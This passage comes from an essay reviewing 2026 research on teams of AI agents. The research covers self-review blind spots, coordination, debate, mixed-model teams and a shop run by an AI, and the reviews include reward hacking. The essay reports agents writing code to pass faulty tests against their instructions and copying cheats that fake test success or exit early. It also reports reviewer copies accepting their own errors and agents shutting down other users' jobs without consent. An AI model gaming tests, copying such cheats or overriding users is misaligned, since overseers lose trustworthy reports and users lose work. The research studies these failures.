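Those figures describe different models. The most direct evidence on copies comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images. A fresh session of each model judged whether the model's own answer was correct, and on average accepted 71% of the wrong answers.

To test whether the models were just lenient towards all errors, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios between 2.3 and 8.5. At those ratios, a reviewer that accepted half of another model's mistakes would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

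Even when the proposed answer was hidden, a fresh session working on a question the model had got wrong before gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. If heater reviewers that each miss 30% of flaws repeated 79% of one another's misses, the correlation between their misses would be 0.7, which is higher than the earlier example assumed. Nine such reviewers would count for about as much as 1.4 independent ones. But these were small models looking at difficult images, and larger models reading test reports may behave differently.

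Copies accepted fewer wrong answers when they were asked a narrower question. Jin and colleagues propose a method in which the model identifies a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a plausible alternative. A fresh session then reports that detail without seeing either answer, and the report determines whether the original answer stands. This method accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that only hid the answer. At the heater company, a reviewer might record the temperature at which the thermostat cuts out instead of judging whether the heater is safe.

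Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over the Claude pair may only reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song also could not confirm that all the records of the Claude reviews were unedited.

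An agent that checks its own work has a similar weakness. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), 249 programs for engineering calculations failed an independent test after the agents had finished checking them. For 71 of those programs, the agent's check contained the same error or unproven assumption.

Copies do find different things when they look in different places. Anthropic had 45 instances of Mythos Preview search open-source software for security flaws while sharing a forum, and they found 266. Separate instances, each working alone on an assigned section, found 21, only 12 of which the group also found. About half of the group's finds were outside the code that the separate instances were told to search, which explains much of the difference.

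### Making the same choice at the same moment

A sensible choice can cause trouble when every copy makes it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents wrote short stories on subjects of their choice, and several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

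The consequences were worse when the agents shared a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with a fixed capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The queue stalled because so many agents did this at once; one alone would only have been a nuisance.

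Copies can also struggle to split up work if they cannot talk. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies collect eight balls, choosing at the same time without exchanging messages. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With the randomness in the model's answers turned off, no pair finished. Naming one copy Leader and the other Follower made no difference, because after each collision both changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

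Randomness helps copies make different choices, but not reliably. Two copies choosing at random among K balls pick different ones with probability 1 − 1/K at best, which is 87.5% for eight balls and 50% for the last two. Randomness also hurts when both copies need to choose the same thing, such as a load that takes two to lift. Some randomness may be unavoidable, since *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) cites a proof that identical agents without randomness or a central coordinator cannot reach the best result in games of this kind.

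Yuan and colleagues found a remedy that relies on the copies' similarity. Each copy worked out how the whole team should divide the task and took the part that matched its own role. Because the copies reasoned alike, they tended to arrive at the same plan. The success rate was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when each copy tried to predict what the other would do.

Most companies would let their copies talk to one another, but in Anthropic's game-building experiment, communication did not always lead to collaboration. Agents on older models edited the same files and often abandoned their work when the edits conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Agents that work this way are unlikely to catch one another's mistakes if they rarely open one another's files.

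### Groups that knew the answer between them

Anthropic also ran a version of the hidden-profile experiment, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these favoured the better option. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Each model's groups did this 400 times.

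Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the models could weigh the evidence, and the groups went wrong because their members did not pool it. The student groups in the original experiment had failed in the same way.

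A group that learns to trust a lone member with unusual facts may also become easier to mislead. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The strongest model did well on both tests, so a model can be good both at using a lone member's facts and at resisting false reports.

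### How cheating spreads through a team

Copies may also repeat a colleague's misconduct, even when they know it breaks a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them instances of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test expected, which its instructions forbade.

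When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions that showed whether the system had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
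|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% cheated | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 68% | 94% |

Luna cheated 44% of the time without any example, probably because it read a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, and many said so in their reasoning. But no honest solution could pass, and the record also showed agents how to pass by cheating. This may be why most agents copied even a cheat that the record labelled as rejected.

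In one experiment, another instance of Luna reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected work stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat there cheated themselves. The reviewer's result is very different from the one with medical images because a copy is a poor check on mistakes the model cannot see, but can be an excellent check on violations of a rule the model knows and breaks anyway.

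Warnings from an honest agent reduced cheating if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record showed it as accepted. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round because Vaid had instructed it to. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and where they posted warnings it reached only 12%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem within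 one conversation, but mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. If that holds more widely, replacing instances regularly would limit cheating.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently from all the other models. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Other versions, other results

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to cheat on programming tests, then gave the resulting code to other models as examples. One cheat used a settings file to make failed tests look like passes. Another made the test program exit early and report success. The table shows how often models cheated after seeing ten examples. The last column covers only agents that had seen the settings file and whose first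 attempt had failed. It would be a mistake to conclude that Claude models resist copying these cheats and GPT models don't.

| Model | Copied the settings file | Copied the early exit | Cheated after failing once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 almost never copied a cheat straight away, but it often did so once honest attempts had failed. In a test of first attempts alone, it would have seemed nearly immune. Claude Opus 4.7's low figure in the last column is not reassuring, because many of its agents had already passed by cheating.

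Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will become more common as coders learn from one another's accepted work. Suppose each coder reads k earlier programs. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them contains a cheat, and u the chance that it solves the problem honestly when none does. The cheat spreads if

kθ / u > 1

With five programs and a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is 0.63 when coders solve 80% of problems, so honest work displaces the cheat. When they solve 30%, the ratio is 1.67 and the cheat spreads. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, the cheat became more common after the agent that introduced it had left, and the comments defending it became more persuasive. This gives some experimental support, at least for programmers, to the earlier worry that safety instances might approve slightly worse heaters each time because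 their predecessors had.

Review also reduced cheating here. Asking a coder whether its program really solved the problem lowered the cheating rate for every model. Separate reviewers stopped most cheats, but most reviewers let more through if they could see that the program had passed its tests. The strictest also rejected some honest work.

### Small groups can mislead about large ones

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a reason not to assume that a thousand copies will behave like the ten they tested together. In the paper's game, agents from a one-model population are paired, and each agent in a pair chooses one of two words. They gain points if they match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. The population nearly always agrees on one word, although nobody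 asks it to.

The word a group settles on can differ from what a single agent would choose. Some groups exaggerated a preference that the individual agents had, and some developed one even though the individuals were neutral. GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 every time. Other groups reversed the individual preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

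The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The models are now old, and most of the large groups were simulations based on the models' recorded probabilities. The game also has no facts to discover and no right answer, so it is a better guide to how copies might settle on a habit, such as how to word a safety certificate, than to whether they would notice an overheating fault.

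### When every copy holds firm

The simple calculation earlier suggested that a firm of copies might stop either all of ten harmful plans or none of them. Vaid's results come close to both extremes. Nearly every Luna agent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and no Opus 5.5 agent did. This suggests that every copy can share the same disposition, whether good or bad. In a human team, some people would probably have cheated and others would not.

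Copies with the same weights do not always act alike, though. In the experiment with an AI reviewer, about a third of the Luna agents that saw the cheat went on to cheat. Copies seem to behave identically mainly when the situation pushes the model strongly one way. In borderline cases, chance or small differences between problems can lead them to act differently. A company could then have some honest members to rely on, but it would not know in advance which ones.

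A perfect record in 84 cases doesn't prove that a model never cheats. If the cases were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%, or 35 cheaters in a company of 1,000. The record also applies to only one version of the model. Opus 4.7 copied cheats readily in Hu and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different cheats. When a company updates its model, it changes the disposition in every department at once.

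### What would settle the question

For honest mistakes, researchers need to compare a copy with a different model that is equally good at the job, a comparison Song's experiment did not make. They could plant flaws in test reports and have both kinds of reviewer correct the reports. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), in which Claude and Codex review each other's programs, has a sensible scoring method that evaluates the final program and counts the errors the reviewer introduced as well as those it fixed. If copies and equally skilled outsiders left the same number of flaws, shared weights would matter less than the correlations suggest.

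Vaid proposes testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. Researchers could run the same test outside programming, on sales reports or safety certificates, for weeks instead of a few rounds. They should also include tasks that honest agents keep failing, since GPT-5.5 looked safe until its first attempts failed.

To establish that fewer than one copy in 1,000 will cheat, testers would need about 3,000 independent cases with no cheating. They would then have to repeat the test with teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies. If the larger teams behaved worse, tests on small teams could not show that a whole company of copies was safe.

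## Can useful disagreement be built among AI agents, and at what cost?

If copies of one model share blind spots and follow one another's bad examples, a company of copies needs some agents that will disagree with the rest. It could give copies opposed roles, fine-tune them differently, buy models from several developers, or have agents answer to different people. But the disagreement has to improve decisions often enough to justify the delay it causes.

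### A manager with the shopkeeper's faults

The easiest way to create a critic is to give another copy of the model a stricter job. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a Claude agent called Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone, lost money and handed out discounts too freely. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's financial requests. In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says Cash had the same underlying model.

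After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Refunds and credits cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount usually costs only part of it.

The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. Claudius had also received better tools and a newer model, and there was no similar shop without a chief executive to compare it with. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

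Cash also shared many of Claudius's blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract that set the price in advance for a large January order of onions, neither agent objected. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the shop in their newsroom staged a "boardroom coup" against Cash, according to the newspaper's account in To Vima. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, and a new job title did not change the effects of that training.

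### Critics and debaters drawn from one model

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) reports a controlled test in which three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, playing a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, judged whether a text supported a claim. They judged separately, read one another's arguments and judged again, and a fixed rule combined their verdicts. Across six sets of questions, the panel ranged from 8.5 percentage points more accurate than a single agent to 4.4 points less accurate. The single agent ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the gains may not have come from the debate. Compared with a reasoning model, the panel was slightly less accurate on the set where it had gained the most.

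Most second-round arguments stayed close to what the agents had written in the first. The panel differed from the single agent mainly by demanding more evidence. On one set of questions, it caught 10.7 points more of the unsupported claims but accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. If the heater company told a copy to be sceptical, it might likewise find more faults but hold back more sound heaters. Ji also rewrote the roles. The best version raised the score by five or six points, but the panel got 49 of 120 test questions wrong with every version.

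*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets out two theories of when debate should help. In one, identical agents treat one another's answers as votes. Suppose a copy starts with a tally of seven votes for the right answer and three for the wrong one, and so answers correctly 70% of the time. It then hears from another copy, which is also right 70% of the time, and adds that answer to its tally. On average, its new chance of being right is

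(7 + 0.7) / (10 + 1) = 0.7

The copy may have become more or less sure, but on average it is no more accurate. Under the other theory, debate can beat a vote if at least one member starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative. Together, the two theories suggest that copies gain from debate when one of them has something the others lack, such as the test reports.

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents voted on an answer and then debated it. With two models, debate raised accuracy by only about one point over the first vote, and it had no clear effect with a third. Debate also made the agents more likely to be wrong together. This supports Törnberg's proposal that reviewers record their judgements before seeing one another's.

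Sharper arguments don't necessarily change agents' minds either. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three agents debate 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies but only 10–19% of hostile ones. Yet they kept their original answer through the whole debate more than 90% of the time, whether the committee used one model or several. The questions had no right answers, so keeping an opinion was not a mistake. But a manager who watched the sales and safety instances argue could overestimate how much either was reconsidering.

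Personal backgrounds are also a poor source of useful differences. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, gave small models personas that varied in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. This lowered the accuracy of teams of equals by 1.35 points on average. Teams in which a leader made the final decision did 5.26 points worse than teams of equals that voted.

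### Members with different training

There is little evidence on fine-tuning copies separately. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a team of five agents combined two versions of one small Qwen model, one trained for debate and one trained in the ordinary way. It averaged 56.9% on four tests, compared with 52.4% for a team without debate training. But the second team also included an older Qwen model, and debate training may help whether or not the members differ. The comparison therefore can't show what a company would gain by training its safety and sales copies separately.

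Models from different developers find different errors. In Song's experiment with planted errors, two sessions of the same Claude model shared 52% of their correct findings, while Claude and an outside model shared 37–46%. The outside models did better than Claude at reviewing documents but worse on code. They also have their own gaps in knowledge. In 136 of their 1,995 false alarms, they wrongly treated a feature or tool as nonexistent.

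AI models still resemble one another more than human experts do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Points raised by two different AI models were similar in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two different people.

Mixing models can also make it harder for agents to work together. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, put teams of three agents in a survival game. An agent could do some tasks alone, such as making tools, while others needed two or three agents to act together or in quick succession. The researchers tested six mixed teams and compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each model played alongside two copies of itself.

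The mixed teams scored 1.1 percentage points higher on the ordinary tasks but 3.3 points lower on coordination, a drop of about a third from what the same models had scored with their own copies. All six teams did worse on coordination. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have different habits of communicating and planning, but they call the results from six teams initial evidence. Which model played which role also mattered. One team scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner, while its models had averaged 11.9% with copies of themselves.

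A mixed team may fail to use the right answer even when one of its members has it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four different models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each test.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion, then vote | Best single model | Discussion, with the likely expert named | At least one member right |
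|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 83 | 86 | 86.5 | 86 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73 | 76 | 78 | 83 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 44 | 51 | 52 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 14 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 61 | 63 | 73.5 | 75 | 79 |

Discussion beat a plain vote on every test, a better result than copies of one model usually get from discussion. But the company would have done slightly better by asking its best model alone, for much less money. The teams scored 6.3–41.1% below what they could have achieved by always following a member who was right. When the researchers named the member with the most expertise on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five tests. A real company would seldom know this in advance, though it could keep records of which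 model tends to be right on which topics.

Transcripts from separate experiments by Pappu and colleagues suggest why expertise gets lost. Teams had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon, and one member had the correct reasoning. Even when the others knew who this was, they often proposed placing items halfway between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that did this more often did worse. The same habit gave some protection against sabotage, as team results hardly suffered when the researchers told one member to undermine the ranking. These experiments used older, smaller models, and some of the teams were made up of copies of one model.

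Debate also narrows the range of ideas when the agents come from different model families. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate raised the rated quality of ideas from 79.2 to 85.6 but reduced a measure of their variety from 3.41 to 3.29. A modified debate, which among other things gave each agent its own "cognitive lens", raised variety to 3.91, with quality at 84.3. So assigned perspectives may be more useful for coming up with heater designs than for checking them.

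### An agent for each person

Agents with opposed instructions have a real conflict when they serve people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. Each team ran on a single model. The users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

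In all four settings, groups did worse with separate agents than with one agent serving everyone. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose members could talk got 30% of the best possible value from a shared computing budget, while a single agent got 64%. In a queue for merging software changes, the figures were 81% and 92%. In the clinic, 70.5% of urgent cases ended well with a team, compared with 84.3% with a single agent. In the group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as a team did. Teams that could not communicate failed almost completely in two settings, but in the clinic, where agents shared patient notes, they often matched or beat the teams that could talk.

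The separate agents' problems included inaction and poor communication as well as open conflict. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four members to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders, agents often completed checkout before reading a message from another user's agent. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. These runs usually scored higher for the group, but a higher group score may not help a user whose job was shut down.

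Paliskara and colleagues found ways to remove much of the loss. When they added an agent told to rank the computing jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's clinic teams to 95.3%. In the group orders, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when agents could not check out with unread messages, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. The remedies differed between settings, so a company would have to find its own.

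These scores measure how well the group shared its resources, which is easier for an agent that sees everyone's needs. They don't measure whether users were safer with an agent of their own. If the company's single agent quietly favoured the sales director, the safety director might prefer a separate one, even if the timetable were worse.

### What the delay buys

A critic's usefulness depends on how often it is right. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models from four developers review code written by all ten, half of it correct. The models judged the code correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Lenient reviewers, including the Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the incorrect code. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41–58% of the correct code. A reviewer from another developer would therefore often have disagreed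 with the model that wrote the code, but would not have been much use.

Suppose such a reviewer checks 1,000 batches of heaters, of which 50 are faulty. It rejects 60% of the faulty batches and 45% of the sound ones, which is about as well as any reviewer in this experiment told the two apart. It catches 30 faulty batches and holds up about 428 sound ones. That is about 14 false alarms for each fault caught, compared with 19 if it rejected batches at random. The review pays for itself only if shipping a faulty batch costs more than about 14 times as much as an unnecessary retest, which may well be true if the fault could start a fire but not if it is a spelling mistake in the manual.

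Facts from outside the team helped more than another opinion. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents projects of 20 successive requests. When they told the agent each time its work failed hidden tests and allowed it one repair, the share of projects that ended correctly rose from 51% to 59%. The repairs required 47 to 294 extra calls to the model per project, and the share of projects in which agents broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two percentage points, but wrongly rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain.

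Separate agents also use a lot of computing. In one run through 74 scenarios in *Worse Together*, teams of communicating Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. That was more than half of the 5.4 billion used by all the arrangements together.

Researchers have measured some benefits of disagreement, mainly errors caught, as well as the false alarms and extra work it causes. They have measured much less of what Madison wanted from rivalry, which was protection against abuse of power. The sabotage test comes closest, but it had one bad member among several honest ones, whereas a corrupt chief executive might write everyone's instructions. Dewatripont and Tirole's case for advocates also remains untested for AI, because none of these experiments paid or trained agents to win. Some of the benefit may not require rivals, since appointing a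 safety lead made the teams in the sepsis experiments much safer.

The case for separate loyalties is therefore strongest where an abuse would be catastrophic and the company can tolerate slow decisions. For routine work, the evidence favours one agent with all the information and an outside test of the result. If a company appoints rival agents, it may save some time by hiding their labels.

### A comparison with equal budgets

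Researchers could give several simulated heater companies the same launch to manage and the same number of tokens. One company would have no critic and could spend the tokens a critic would have used on its own checks. Each of the others would have one critic: a copy told to find faults, a separately fine-tuned model, an equally skilled model from another developer, or a copy that answers to the insurer. In half the runs, the critic could also test heaters itself.

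In some runs the researchers would plant honest mistakes in the test reports. In others the sales director would order the agents to hide a fault. The researchers would count the faults caught, the fault-free heaters held back, the days lost, and how often an agent refused the director's order or reported it to someone outside.

If access to the test bench mattered more than the choice of critic, companies should spend money on evidence before buying a second model. If the other developer's model caught more honest mistakes with the same access, different training would be worth paying for. The runs with the director's order would test Madison's idea. If only the insurer's copy reported the fault, separate loyalties would have protected the company in a way that instructions and training had not. If every critic reported it, the company would already have that protection without paying for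 rivalry.

The researchers could then repeat the comparison in a real business. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that the shop experiment has since grown into AI-run stores and cafés. Some could have a critic and others not, with customers who still ask for free items such as tungsten cubes.
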